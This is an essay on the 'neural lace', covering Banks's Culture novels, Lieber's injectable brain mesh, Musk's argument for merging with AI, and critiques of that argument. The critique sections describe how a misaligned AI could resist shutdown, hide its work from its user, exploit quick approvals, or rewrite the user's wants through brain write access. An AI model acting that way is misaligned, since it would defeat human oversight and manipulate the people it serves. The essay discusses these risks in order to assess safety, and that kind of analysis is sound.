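# Neural lace: from Iain M. Banks's novels to Elon Musk's case for merging with AI

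## The neural lace in Banks's novels and how the term reached technology

In the novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks (1954–2013), a neural lace is a brain implant, a computer in the form of a fine mesh that grows through a person's brain and works alongside it. In 2016 the entrepreneur Elon Musk borrowed the term for any fast, whole-brain link between a person and a computer, and argued that people would need one to keep up with artificial intelligence (AI). The two uses overlap less than the shared name suggests. Adding to the confusion, the term has also been used for an electronic mesh that chemists at Harvard injected into mice in 2015.

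Engineers call the real devices in this area brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). A BCI reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or does both. Its bandwidth is the amount of information it carries, measured in bits per second. An implant can output raw electrical data much faster than its user can communicate through it. In AI research, a superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task, and alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to. Both concepts matter in the novels because superintelligences run the society whose citizens have the laces.

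### The device in the novels

That society is the Culture, an interstellar civilisation without money or scarcity. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Banks, Iain M* puts its population at 30 trillion. Banks wrote about the Culture from *Consider Phlebas* (1987) to *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). The Culture Wiki, a fan encyclopedia that gives chapter references, documents the lace in five of the books, beginning with *Excession* (1996).

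In *Surface Detail* (2010), a lace grows from a seed until its filaments run all through the brain, but a full lace adds less than 0.5% to the brain's bulk. The thickest filaments are hollow and can survive a fire that would consume the body. The thinnest are invisible to the naked eye, and less advanced civilisations usually cannot detect a lace. In *Excession*, a lace outside the head is a glistening blue mesh of wires, light and slippery to the touch.

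The lace's functions vary from book to book. In *Excession* it carries speech and data to and from the brain, wakes its owner when an urgent message arrives, and can display a virtual screen over one eye while half the brain attends to the real world. In *Matter* (2008) it connects to the information networks of alien societies and lets its owner deal directly with machines. In *Surface Detail* a person can use a lace to steer a machine as if it were part of the body. Even the communications are optional, according to a passage in *The Hydrogen Sonata*.

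Critics tend to focus on the lace's role in memory. Fetlińska (2018), in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, describes an implant that grows with the brain and gives perfect recall, access to a database and a digital record of memories and personality. Recall is not quite perfect in *Look to Windward* (2000), where a lace works to keep memory loss small but people who live for centuries still find their personalities changing. Fetlińska quotes a scene from *Excession* that shows how much the lace helps. A man has his removed for a month-long festival on the theme of primitivism. He enjoys having to ask people for information, then discovers how bad he is at remembering their names. Characters in the book treat the implant as ordinary. Ulver Seich has never altered her body "apart from the neural lace of course, but that didn't count".

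After many years in place, the most complete kind of lace can also hold a copy of its owner's mind, which Banks calls a mind-state. The plot of *Surface Detail* depends on this ability. Lededje Y'breq is a slave on a planet outside the Culture, and the man who owns her kills her. The lace in her head transmits her mind-state about 3,500 light years to a Culture ship, where she wakes in a simulation and learns that she has the right to a new body. According to the Strange Horizons review, a visiting Culture ship had given her the lace years before without her knowledge.

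It was a kind act, and it was also brain surgery on somebody who had not agreed to it.

A lace is also dangerous because it can change brain activity as well as record it, an ability engineers call write access. In *Surface Detail*, according to The Culture Wiki, an enemy who corrupts a lace might gain control of its owner, at least in extreme conditions where the lace has no outside support. In *Matter*, laces monitor their owners' other implants in case an attacker tries to disable them by stealth. A lace can be removed without harm, though one method in *Surface Detail* takes a year, during which the mesh withers and the body absorbs most of it.

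Mind-reading is a separate threat, and only custom protects people from it. The Culture's machines can read human minds, but Fetlińska points out that they regard even thinking about it as the worst of bad manners, since thought and memory are almost the only private property the Culture recognises. The *Grey Area*, a ship in *Excession*, reads minds anyway, and continues even though the other ships despise and avoid it.

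### Who holds power in the Culture

The ships have opinions about one another because each is a person. Each ship's intelligence is a Mind, Banks's name for the superintelligent AIs that run the Culture. A Mind also usually manages each Orbital, one of the ring-shaped artificial worlds where most citizens live. Banks says in The Courier's *Author Iain M Banks on latest Culture novel Surface Detail*, "Very high level Artificial Intelligence runs the planets and space ships and so on."

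Banks (1994) described the arrangement at length two years before *Excession* in *A Few Notes on the Culture*, an essay that the novelist Ken MacLeod posted to an internet newsgroup for him. The ships do not need people to run them. The humans aboard, and the independent robots of roughly human intelligence called drones, have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Any citizen, human or machine, can call a referendum, and everyone has one vote. But a supervising machine usually carries out the result, and humans serve more as liaison officers than as decision-makers. On a ship, even the most arrogant Minds "at least pretend to listen" when their guests want a detour to see a supernova.

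Critics differ over how uncomfortable this should make a reader. In *Iain M. Banks*, Leach (2018) argues that humans relate to Minds roughly as children do to parents. She discusses the terminal, a pen-sized communicator that does some of what a lace does, but from outside the head. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a terminal can relay the scream of someone falling off a cliff so that the local AI sends a drone to catch them in mid-air, and stories in which things go wrong traditionally begin with someone leaving their terminal behind. Leach also insists that humans and Minds have equal rights. In "The State of the Art", a ship lets one of its people stay behind on Earth, even though it thinks he is making a mistake, because it cannot honestly judge him mad. He has real freedom to make that choice, although the ship had the power to stop him.

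The lace gives every citizen who wants it a direct connection to the Culture's machines, but it does not make people equal to Minds. Fetlińska attributes this to the limits of the brain, which cannot get bigger, has a fixed supply of energy and relies on slow cells, whereas a Mind can occupy a ship several kilometres long. In *Excession*, even a drone, a far lesser machine than a Mind, needs under two seconds to check all its systems, scan its surroundings and reflect on its predicament. With help from the drug glands in Culture citizens' heads, a lace can raise the speed of a person's awareness to something near an AI's, as The Culture Wiki records from *Surface Detail*. But speed is only part of the difference. In *Matter*, the picture of an information network that a lace presents to its owner can be close to overwhelming, yet it is a fraction of what a Mind routinely takes in.

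The link is about as good as a writer could imagine, but the people who have it still depend on the Minds' goodwill for their safety. Banks knew he had to explain that goodwill, and he did so through the way the Culture builds its AIs. Fetlińska points to a passage in *Look to Windward* on the folly of making a mind greater than your own that loathes you and might look for ways to exterminate you. The Culture's AIs therefore carry something of the character of the species that first made them. Other civilisations in the novel have tried to build "perfect" AIs with no trace of their makers' values, but such AIs nearly always leave the material universe at once. In the essay, Banks adds that the designers, who for most of the Culture's history have themselves been AIs, make each new AI want to live, to experience and to understand, and to enjoy its own thinking. A few still turn out badly,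 and the Culture offers them redesign, a smaller role or supervised exile.

In present-day terms, this is a story about AI alignment that worked, and the lace plays no part in it. In the essay, Banks presents joining minds to machines as a fashion. The Culture has passed through ages of "extensive human-machine interfacing", and by the time of the novels its people have returned, "probably temporarily", to something more classical. Some individuals have their personalities copied into AIs when they die. Banks never suggests that anyone does these things for protection against the Minds.

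Banks seems to have believed a good deal of this about the real future. Roberts (2014), a researcher who interviewed him by email in 2010, asked how far his writing endorsed the Culture's point of view, and he answered "Probably too much". He thought AI was inevitable, barring catastrophe, and compared arguments about whether it was possible to the old proofs that no rocket could lift its own weight into orbit, which did not account for rockets built in stages. He considered arguments about what AIs would be like worth having but premature. He hoped people might invent AIs "smarter and more decent than we are", which would at least give humanity some perspective on itself.

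He was more pessimistic about humans. He told Roberts that they were probably too xenophobic and too aggressive to manage a Culture without changes to their genes, and that they would also have to build AIs and then "let them be themselves", which he called "another big ask". The essay has the same mixture of hope and doubt. Banks accepts that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with their makers, and argues only that it is "quite possible" they would agree to help. He was writing fiction, and he offered a hope and a sketch of a mechanism without claiming to show that a superintelligence would be decent.

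### The mesh in the syringe

People often describe the neural lace as something a doctor would inject. That idea comes from the paper "Syringe-injectable electronics", not from Banks's novels. A team under Charles Lieber, a chemist then at Harvard, published it in *Nature Nanotechnology* in June 2015, two years after Banks died.

The team made its device flat, using ordinary chip-making methods, and then dissolved the base. This left a mesh that was 90% open space, rather like chicken wire, Lieber explained in Alzforum's *Injectable Electronics Unfold in the Brain, Record Neurons*. The mesh was flexible enough to go through a needle with a bore about 30 times narrower than the mesh. Lieber's group had been working with nanowires for years and had noticed that their mesh curled up in liquid. It looked like a polymer, he recalled in IEEE Spectrum's *Injectable Electronics Give Neurology a Shot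 to the Brain*, and they wondered whether they could "just suck this stuff into a syringe and inject it".

After testing the mesh on cultured neurons, the researchers injected it into the brains of live mice, in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and in one of the fluid-filled cavities. The mesh was rolled up like a scroll when it went in, and it relaxed towards its natural shape over about an hour. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Injectable Device Delivers a Nano-View of the Brain*, the mesh knitted closely with the surrounding tissue, provoked little long-term immune reaction and recorded neural activity through several channels at once. In Scientific American's *Injectable Brain Implant Spies on Individual Neurons*, Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University who was not involved in the work, called it "a very creative new approach"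 to recording from large numbers of neurons.

Lieber's mesh, a soft web that opens out among living brain cells, sounds like the lace in Banks's novels, so it is easy to see how it got the name. The name has stuck even in scientific writing. The review *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* describes the method under the heading "Injectable 'Neural Lace'". The resemblance is mostly in shape. Banks's lace grows from a seed, spreads through the brain and is itself a computer, whereas Lieber's mesh is complete before it is injected and stays where the needle leaves it. The mesh consists of sensors and the wiring that connects them to a contact pad outside the tissue, where the researchers attach their instruments.

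The mesh has done well as a scientific tool. According to Harvard's announcement, *Injectable electronics holds promise for basic neuroscience, treatment of neuro-degenerative diseases* (2015), Lieber's first aim after the 2015 paper was to find out how tissue would react to it over longer periods. *Bioinspired flexible electronics for seamless neural interfacing and chronic recording*, a review of the field, cites later studies in which researchers placed the mesh within about 20 micrometres of a target. The mesh caused little inflammation over periods of months to a year, while a flat polymer film drew a thick build-up of the brain's scar-forming and immune cells. Such scarring can cut a long-term implant off from the neurons it is there to record.

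Since then, researchers have worked mainly on better ways to insert the mesh and cover more of the brain. In *Stitching Flexible Electronics into the Brain*, Lee, Lin and colleagues (2023), including Lieber, threaded one long flexible probe through four sites in a mouse's brain and got stable signals from all of them through a single lightweight connector. *Multi‐Channel Neural Interface for Neural Recording and Neuromodulation* describes how another group avoided rolling up the mesh. They glued the open mesh to a thin polymer carrier, slid both into a mouse's brain, and pulled the carrier out once the glue had dissolved.

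Four sites is progress, but still far from a mesh through the whole brain, and these experiments were all in mice. In 2015 Lieber had mentioned Parkinson's disease as a possible human use, if the mesh proved safe.

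## Musk's case for merging with AI

Musk brought the neural lace into the debate about AI in early June 2016 at the Code Conference, a technology event in California. He said that even a benign AI would get so far ahead of people that it would treat them as pets. According to the South China Morning Post's *Elon Musk calls for brain computers to avoid becoming pets to AI*, he told the audience, "I don't love the idea of being a house cat," and proposed adding a layer of AI to the brain.

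Musk took Banks's name for the device but not much of its design. He imagined inserting one through the jugular vein, since blood vessels already lead to the brain's neurons, which use a lot of energy. Hoffman, in *Elon Musk Thinks A.I. Will Take Over*, quotes Musk's tweet from that Friday, in which he called a neural lace "the thing that really matters for humanity to achieve symbiosis with machines". Musk had not yet said that he was building one. At the conference, he said "Somebody's got to do it" and that he thought he should if nobody else did, according to Digital Trends' *Elon Musk thinks we should insert ‘neural laces’ into our brains* (2016). He founded Neuralink, his BCI company, the same year.

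Between 2016 and 2019 he filled in the rest of the argument. In order, it goes like this:

1. AI will become far more intelligent than people.
2. Nobody is going to stop it.
3. Even a kind AI would leave people behind, with about as much say in events as a house cat. An unkind one would be worse.
4. People are already cyborgs, because their phones and computers work as a digital layer on top of the brain.
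5. The link between the brain and that layer is extremely slow, above all on the way out.
6. A slow link leaves the AI separate from its user, and a separate AI is more likely to turn on people. A fast enough link would make the AI part of the user.

Engineers should therefore widen the link, offer it to everyone who wants it, and do so before superintelligence gets too far ahead.

The fullest version of Musk's case is in *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, a 38,000-word essay from April 2017 by the blogger Tim Urban, who interviewed Musk for it on Wait But Why. Urban argues that nobody will stop AI. He pictures humanity as a single giant, the Human Colossus, which has accumulated knowledge since people learned to speak and keeps inventing better technology because its only motive is to create value. It has already handed physical work to machines and information storage to computers,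 and thinking is next. Musk came to the same view through his own experience. In 2015 he told Urban that "we shouldn't build it", but two years later he had decided that his warnings were "clearly having no impact" and that he had better help to develop AI in a good way.

Musk bases his claim about house cats on what happened to other primates. In Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines* (2018), he said that once humans became much smarter than their relatives, they pushed gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees into small corners of the world. Malice had little to do with it. Urban makes the same point about animals in general, which suffer most when people are simply pursuing their own ends. Musk told him that being a house cat would be one of the good outcomes.

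### A third layer for the brain

Musk explains merging with AI by comparing it to the way the human brain already works. In his simplified anatomy, the limbic system supplies instincts and urges, and the cortex does the thinking. In *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016), he told Sam Altman that the two work well together. Altman then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and he and Musk had helped found the AI lab OpenAI the year before. Musk said the two parts of the brain sometimes conflict, but he had never met anyone who wanted to get rid of either. An AI would be a third layer, and it would work with the cortex as the cortex works with the limbic system. A crude version of this layer already exists in email, phones and applications, which in Musk's view make their owners "effectively superhuman".

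The comparison gives Musk an example of a cleverer system serving a simpler one. In August 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he said that the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system yet works largely to keep it happy. His main example was the enormous amount of thought that people put into finding sex. An AI in the same position would take its goals from the limbic system, by way of the cortex, and people would still have a use in a world of superintelligences, as "a source of will".

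Musk also uses the comparison to describe how a merger would feel. Nobody says "my limbic system is hungry", and Urban reasons that a person whose AI layer solved a problem would likewise say "I got it". A disagreement with the AI would feel like being in two minds. In Wait But Why, Musk says, "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you." Urban admits that he struggled to hold on to this idea. He understood it one night, but when he tried to explain it to a friend the next day, both ended up confused.

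Musk's argument then depends on the speed of the link. People take in a lot through their eyes and ears but can reply only by talking, typing or swiping a screen, so Musk calls them "particularly output bound". In Dubai in February 2017, he estimated that a person typing on a phone produces about 10 bits per second, compared with a trillion for a computer. He told Urban that an AI would carry on without people because they would be "too slow to talk to". By 2024 he was comparing the AI's experience to talking to a tree, telling Fridman that somebody might sincerely want to make a plant happy but the plant isn't saying much.

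In the house cat comparison, the AI is a powerful owner who is indifferent to humans or, at best, fond of them. The tree comparison adds that slow human output would be a problem even for an AI that is trying to help, because a person who means well still cannot find out what a tree wants.

Musk conceded that the slowness of speech may help people, because they have to work out what matters most in an idea to compress it into a few syllables. He expects that people with a faster link would become more long-winded, much as software grew bloated once computers had memory to spare, but he still prefers the greater capacity.

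### Three promises

Musk's statements run together three promises that are worth pulling apart, because a device could keep one of them and break the others.

The most modest claim is that people will keep pace with AI. *Wiring the Brain for AI* quotes Musk at Neuralink's 2019 launch event: "Even under a benign AI, we will be left behind." With a fast link, people would at least have the option "to go along for the ride". That would be useful even if AI were perfectly safe, but it would not in itself restrain an unsafe AI or give people control over what AI does.

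Musk also makes a political promise, that many people will share power over AI. In the 2016 interview he said he was less worried, at first, about an AI developing a will of its own than about who would control it. A dictator might steal a powerful system, or send an intelligence agency to do it. He proposed making AI widely available, which he gave as the reason for founding OpenAI, and combining that with a fast link to the cortex. In 2018 he told Axios that the aim was a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not hold a monopoly on it. He explained the logic to Urban by saying that a single Superman with Hitler's personality would be a serious problem, but that nobody would have much to fear from any one Superman if everybody came from his home planet.

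Urban builds his essay around this idea and borrows Abraham Lincoln's words to explain it. OpenAI would ensure that AI was made by and for the people, and Neuralink would make it *of* the people. What Musk described as "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" would then decide the future together. For that to happen, the number of people who have the link matters at least as much as its speed.

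Musk's boldest claim is that merging would make the AI's will the user's own. AI researchers call the difficulty of controlling a system smarter than its makers the "control problem". On this view, merging would remove the problem because there would be no separate agent to control. Musk told Altman that nobody would need to fear an AI dictator "because we are the AI, collectively". A few months later in Dubai, he was more tentative, saying that a fast interface "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem", according to Dezeen. In Urban's essay, he argued that separate AIs might have goals that conflict with humanity's interests, and that the more "other" an AI is, the more likely it is to turn on people. He reasoned that a tight enough link would stop the AI from being "other".

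Only this last promise makes merger a distinct answer to the alignment problem. The first concerns competence, and societies can spread power without surgery. Yet Musk and Urban keep substituting one promise for another. In the 2016 interview, Musk moves from a faster link to a human-AI "symbiote" to a solved control problem in about four sentences, and he ultimately attributes the solution to the link's wide distribution. When Urban explains why integration would protect people from a rogue AI, he says that AI would be spread among many users and have varied goals, which would create checks and balances. That is an argument for having many AIs, and it would be equally strong or weak if each AI were a separate agent.

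Musk has usually hedged his overall case. In 2016 he presented it as a prediction and "the best of the available alternatives", and invited anyone with a better idea to come forward. When Urban objected that a computer would still think vastly faster than the person attached to it, Musk agreed that more bandwidth would not solve everything, but called it "directionally correct" and asked why anyone would go in a different direction.

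Musk was firmer about the order of events. He told Urban that people should be able to merge with computers before superintelligence got too far along, so the pace of work on BCIs mattered a lot. He had passed over genetic engineering because a child takes twenty years to become an adult, and he did not think people had that long.

### What Musk says now

Musk still talks about merging, but he no longer relies on it as a plan for AI safety. The change was already visible in 2024, when Lex Fridman asked him on his podcast whether Neuralink was the best current approach to AI safety. "It's an idea that may help with AI safety," Musk replied, adding that he wouldn't call it a panacea or a sure thing. He still thought that increasing human output rates by a factor of a thousand to a million or more would help align AI with "collective human will". But that is a smaller claim than the one he made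 in 2016, because better communication would still leave AI separate from people.

Later in the same conversation, Fridman asked Musk how he could build an AI smarter than any human without hurting humanity. By then Musk had his own AI company, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. His answer, which did not mention brain implants, was that the most important thing is for an AI to stick to the truth. He blamed the murders committed by HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, on an instruction to deceive the crew.

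Musk described Neuralink as a medical company that would move on to enhancement. A new implant always carries some risk, so he wanted to start with the patients who had most to gain, such as people with spinal injuries or total blindness. Healthy people could follow after thousands of patients had used the device for years. He said "Let's give people superpowers," and hoped to go beyond restoring normal function even in the first group by giving paralysed people a faster connection to computers than anybody has now.

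In June 2025 Musk spoke to students at a Y Combinator event. According to Summify's *Elon Musk*, a machine-written summary of the talk, he expected superintelligence within a year or two, before Neuralink's implants were in wide use. If the summary is right, he was predicting the sequence he had warned Urban against. For safety, he relied on truthful AIs with empathy for humanity, and on competition among perhaps ten leading systems to stop any one of them from taking over. This would still divide power, but among perhaps ten AIs rather than billions of people merged with AI through implants.

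The following month he launched a new version of Grok and said AI would most likely be good for humanity. Fortune (2025) reported that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't, because he would at least like to be alive to see it.

His remarks in 2026 were consistent with this. In June, The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026) reported comments attributed to him that the company could restore speech, sight and walking, and might one day provide "superhuman cybernetic abilities". Ashlee Vance, Musk's biographer, has been visiting Neuralink since 2018. His LIFE cover story about the company's first patient, *The Merge*, treats the fusion of human and artificial intelligence as something Musk expects to happen.

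Musk had long warned that humanity might turn out to be only the "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. In October, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), he suggested that playing this part could count as success if it meant that superintelligence spread beyond Earth. He remained concerned about AI safety. But a bootloader stops running once it has done its job, and the neural lace was supposed to prevent a similar fate for humanity.

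### Other advocates

Altman made his own case for merging in a 2017 blog post titled "The Merge", in which humanity would either merge successfully with AI or be its bootloader. He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will fight over it, so the best hope is to become one species. The merger could involve electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. He also thought it had already begun, and McGill (2025), in *The Merge*, quotes his evidence: "Our phones control us and tell us what to do when". Musk, by contrast, thinks phones give people extra powers.

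Altman has since co-founded a BCI company, Merge Labs, and OpenAI joined its first funding round in January 2026. The company wants to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound, without putting implants into brain tissue. Its stated purpose is to bring biological and artificial intelligence together to increase human ability and agency. OpenAI described its investment as a way to make using AI more natural.

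Trent McConaghy, a Canadian engineer who works on AI and blockchains, stays closest to Musk's original argument. He thinks that competition between companies and countries makes a lasting pause in AI development unrealistic, and that humans will be safe alongside superintelligence only if they can match its power. He concludes that engineers should develop BCIs faster, a programme he calls "bci/acc". He would begin with consumer devices that need no surgery, so that a mass market pays for each increase in bandwidth.

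## Would a merger make AI safer?

Musk promises that merging with AI will let people keep pace with it, that each person's AI will share that person's will, and that many people will share power over AI. Even if surgeons could fit a fast, two-way, whole-brain link to anyone who wanted one, these promises could still fail, because none of them depends on hardware alone.

Few writers have examined these promises in detail. The blogger niplav looked for a proper account of how brain-computer interfaces would help with alignment, found none, and collected the arguments on both sides in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021). The blogger claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment, but the philosophers Erler and Müller also find Musk's reasons for merging much clearer than his account of how it would happen (*AI as IA*, 2025).

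### Keeping pace

niplav's main objection is that "merging", in most proposals, just means faster interaction. Someone at a keyboard can already rate an AI's answers, inspect its workings and study its decisions. An implant would let them do the same things more quickly, which multiplies their oversight by some fixed amount. The AI's ability, meanwhile, keeps growing.

niplav's example is a BCI that makes people twice as good at supervising AI. To put numbers on it, imagine a supervisor who can check 100 decisions an hour, and an AI that makes 100. The implant raises the supervisor's rate to 200, so there is time to check everything twice. Then the AI doubles in speed and the spare time disappears. When it doubles again, half its decisions go unchecked. In general, a k-fold improvement in oversight lasts for log₂(k) doublings of the AI. That is one doubling for a twofold gain, and about ten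 for the thousandfold gain at the bottom of Musk's 2024 range. Even this is generous to the implant, since it assumes that a cleverer AI's decisions are no harder to judge.

An advocate could reply that ten doublings might be long enough to solve alignment by other means. BCIs might also improve the quality of human thought, not only its speed. niplav suggests that a person might hold eleven items in working memory instead of seven, or send a colleague a complete mental model instead of spending an afternoon explaining it. niplav thinks the devices could be pivotal if safety researchers had them to themselves for a while. That is doubtful, because the people making AI more capable would want them too, and then both kinds of research would speed up. After going through all the arguments, niplav raised their estimate of the value of BCI research for alignment by a factor of about 1.5, but still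 preferred other approaches.

Another problem with pairing a human and an AI is that the human becomes the bottleneck once the AI passes human ability. Until then, the AI is usually the weaker partner and limits what the two can do together. Afterwards, the AI has to wait for a slower brain and translate its ideas, which may be increasingly alien, into concepts a person can follow. A rival AI with no human attached doesn't have to do either, so it outcompetes the pair.

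This is a problem for Musk's case, which begins with the claim that nobody will stop AI. If competition is too strong for companies and countries to pause AI development, it will also reward whoever disconnects the human first. A law could require every AI system to keep a human in the loop, but governments able to enforce that law could probably enforce a pause too.

*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) uses a simple mathematical model to derive a related limit. In the model, an implant can add unlimited machine processing, so the total capacity of brain and machine has no ceiling. But Kitamura assumes that any thinking that decides whether a person truly consents to something must happen in the brain. The brain must also handle the information that passes between it and the machine, and that flow cannot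 exceed the brain's own processing capacity. The amount of genuine consent a person can give in an hour therefore has a fixed maximum, however powerful the machine becomes. Kitamura also assumes that AI's ability grows exponentially, so it eventually exceeds any fixed maximum.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption about consent, which a critic could reject. Musk could not easily do so, because he wants people to remain the "source of will", and they would not be if the machine's processing counted as their agreement.

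His best reply is that people need not approve every step, just as a ship's owner can choose the port and leave the navigation to the captain. That seems reasonable, but it gives up on people keeping pace with AI, and it works only if the AI actually pursues the goal they chose.

### One shared will

A link carries information about what a person wants. It does not make the AI at the other end pursue it.

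If the AI has different goals, the link may even give it a reason to get rid of the person. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains that a machine with almost any objective would resist being switched off, even without a fear of death, because it would fail to achieve that objective if it were off. niplav applies this kind of reasoning to merger. If a person can overrule a misaligned AI's plans, a capable AI has reason to remove that person's influence. It could do so without violence, by learning which proposals its user approves without much thought, doing its important work where the user cannot see it, or changing what the user wants.

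An AI that is already aligned will accept correction through a keyboard. An implant may make correction faster and more pleasant, but the AI's safety comes from its alignment.

This dilemma doesn't cover every case. niplav assumes an AI that pursues its goal as far as it can, and concedes that the argument may not apply to other kinds. Alignment may also come in degrees. If an AI mostly does what people ask but sometimes goes wrong, a user with a fast link might follow its reasoning as it happens and catch a bad plan early. niplav includes this possibility in the case for BCIs, and it is probably the best safety argument for a close link. But it treats the AI as a separate agent that needs watching, rather than one that shares a will with the user.

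Musk uses his comparison with the brain to show that a more intelligent system can serve a simpler one. niplav calls the comparison leaky. A misaligned AI would be a more intelligent optimiser than its user and would have different goals, which is not how the limbic system relates to the cortex. Musk's later version, in which the cortex is the intelligent servant, fits better. Still, the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body and can't survive without each other, while an AI could keep running on another computer after its user died. Even in the brain, the cortex doesn't reliably serve the limbic system, since people diet, fast and take vows of celibacy.

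An advocate could answer that engineers should copy this dependence and build an AI whose only goals come from its user's brain. niplav considers several designs roughly like this. In one, the AI shows the user possible outcomes, reads from the brain how desirable each one seems, and works towards the favourites. But the brain probably does not store its final values separately from its habits and plans, in a form an AI could use. In another, engineers find the part of the AI most likely to go wrong, such as long-term planning, and give that job to a person with an implant. This might well be safer, but it would be slow and so vulnerable to competitors. If the user could overwrite the AI's decisions, the AI would again have a reason to remove that power. Any safety these designs offered would come from how engineers built the AI, with the BCI as one component.

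Erler and Müller offer a more philosophical defence, though they discuss AI advisers generally and not implants in particular. According to the "extended mind" thesis, an outside object can become part of someone's mind. The philosopher Andy Clark requires that the object be reliably available, that its information be easy to access, and that its owner accept that information more or less automatically. An AI on a fast link could meet all three conditions, and its reasoning would then be the user's own.

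Erler and Müller point out that the thesis is controversial. Even if it were true, it would be little comfort here, because it requires the user to accept information automatically. That habit is fine when the information is written in a notebook, but it is the one a careful user would most want to avoid with a superintelligence whose aims are uncertain.

### When the device can write

Musk is probably right that an implant can come to feel like part of its owner. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) describe an Australian woman with epilepsy whose implant predicted her seizures. When the company behind it collapsed and she had to have the device removed, she said it was like "taking away a part of me". But she could not have known from that feeling whether the implant was working in her interests. If a user experiences an AI's suggestion as "I got it", a bad suggestion will feel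 as much like the user's own idea as a good one.

Users have difficulty checking a BCI's output even when the device only reads the brain. A typist can see a wrong letter on the screen, whereas a BCI user cannot inspect how the software has interpreted a brain signal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that the software may act within milliseconds and use signals the user is unaware of. They imagine a paralysed person using a robotic arm that detects the brain preparing for a movement before the person is aware of it. If engineers had tuned the software only for performance, it might start moving the arm before the person had decided to move.

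An AI with write access to the brain could exploit this blind spot to control people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that it could steer people's choices or moods towards its own targets, or a company's, and that people might rationalise the results as their own decisions. Over years of use, the brain might also rewire itself around the device. niplav worries about an AI that does this deliberately. People have long experience of others trying to manipulate them through speech, and may have evolved some resistance to it. They have no comparable defence against an attack on their neurons, so a misaligned AI with write access could take over its user and act through them.

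A device that only read the brain would prevent that attack, though an AI could still manipulate people through what it showed them. But Musk's merger needs a device that also puts information into the brain, because the AI's answers are meant to feel like the user's own thoughts.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose giving such systems the duties that the law imposes on doctors and lawyers: loyalty, care and confidentiality. A separate "guardian" model would help enforce them. For the robotic arm, the guardian would let the software use early brain signals to make the arm more responsive, but not to start a movement before the user consciously intended one. These are sensible rules for the devices that companies are building now, which are far from reading minds. One language decoder needed hours of brain scans from a cooperative volunteer and even then produced only paraphrases. For a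 superintelligence, the proposal assumes a trustworthy guardian that can enforce these duties on a system cleverer than any human, and building one would require first solving much of the alignment problem.

### Spreading power

Musk's political promise is that billions of people with AIs of similar strength could keep one another in check. The AIs would not have to be perfect, but they would have to fail independently. That is doubtful if most of them were copies of a few companies' models and shared the same flaws.

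Outsiders could also gain control of the implants. Futurism's *Brain Hacking* reports that 27 neuroscientists, engineers, doctors and ethicists have warned the technology could give companies, hackers and governments new ways to manipulate people. Banks gave the lace the same weakness in *Surface Detail*.

Jack Rafferty (2021) takes the argument furthest and describes BCIs as a threat to humanity's long-term future. Dictatorships fall when their subjects revolt, their officials plot against them or their enemies invade. A government that could read its citizens' brains would find disloyal people before they acted. If it could also alter their brain activity, it could punish a disloyal thought as it occurred, or produce loyalty directly. Nuclear weapons already discourage invasion. Free countries would still sometimes collapse into dictatorship, but no dictatorship would ever become free again,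 so the number of free countries could only fall, even if such collapses were rare.

Rafferty's argument assumes powers that no government has. Stimulating a brain can provoke an emotion, but reliably producing affection for a particular regime is much harder. This does little to help the case for merger, because a link good enough to join a mind to an AI would have to read and write thoughts in fine detail, and a secret police force could use the same technology.

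Wide access also makes the problem harder to contain. Rafferty compares BCIs with nuclear weapons, which governments control largely by restricting materials such as enriched uranium. BCIs don't need such rare materials, and once companies sell them to the public, any country can buy one and take it apart. So the wide distribution Musk wants as a safeguard against monopoly would also give despots the technology.

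Advocates could ask for strong privacy laws, competing manufacturers and implants that only their users control. These would help in countries that respected them. Rafferty expects legislation to lag behind the technology and governments to drop protections in a crisis. Rafferty also considers rougher defences, including electromagnetic pulses that would destroy every neural lace in the area. Encouraging good read-only headsets might reduce demand for surgery, or it might make people want something better.

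The control need not be political, either. The Australian patient lost her implant because a company failed.

### Changing the person

Russell's article suggests an objection that would apply even if implants were secure. He argues that AI became dangerous because of what he calls its standard model, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective that they cannot specify completely or correctly. He calls this "simply bad engineering" and wants to replace it. On that view, the fault is in the machine, and giving its users implants would not fix it. Musk would answer that he cannot make everyone else redesign their machines. Merging has the same problem, because he cannot make everyone else's AI merge with a person, and any that did not would be as dangerous as before.

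In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider discusses Musk's proposal and warns that people who enhance themselves may lose their identity. In *The Future of the Mind*, she imagines someone who gets a chip to improve their working memory, gets another years later to connect to the internet, and keeps going. She asks, "At what point will you even be you?" People usually want enhancements to make their own lives better, so an enhancement that replaced them with someone else would not give them what they wanted.

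Gradual enhancement might be like the ordinary changes of a lifetime. A woman of seventy may have little in common with the girl she was at seven, but few people would say that the girl had died. The comparison gets weaker as the AI does more of the thinking. Musk's plan requires it to do a great deal, since a person with a small, familiar set of improvements would soon fall behind, and the human would become a smaller part of the pair as it came closer to matching a superintelligence. Schneider does not claim to know how much a person can change and still be the same person, and philosophical theories of identity differ on this, which is a reason for caution with an operation whose purpose is survival.

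### What BCIs could still do

The philosopher Robert Long distinguishes merger from two other ways BCIs might matter for AI safety. BCIs could enhance human intelligence, or they could aid alignment by giving researchers better data about what people value and how they think.

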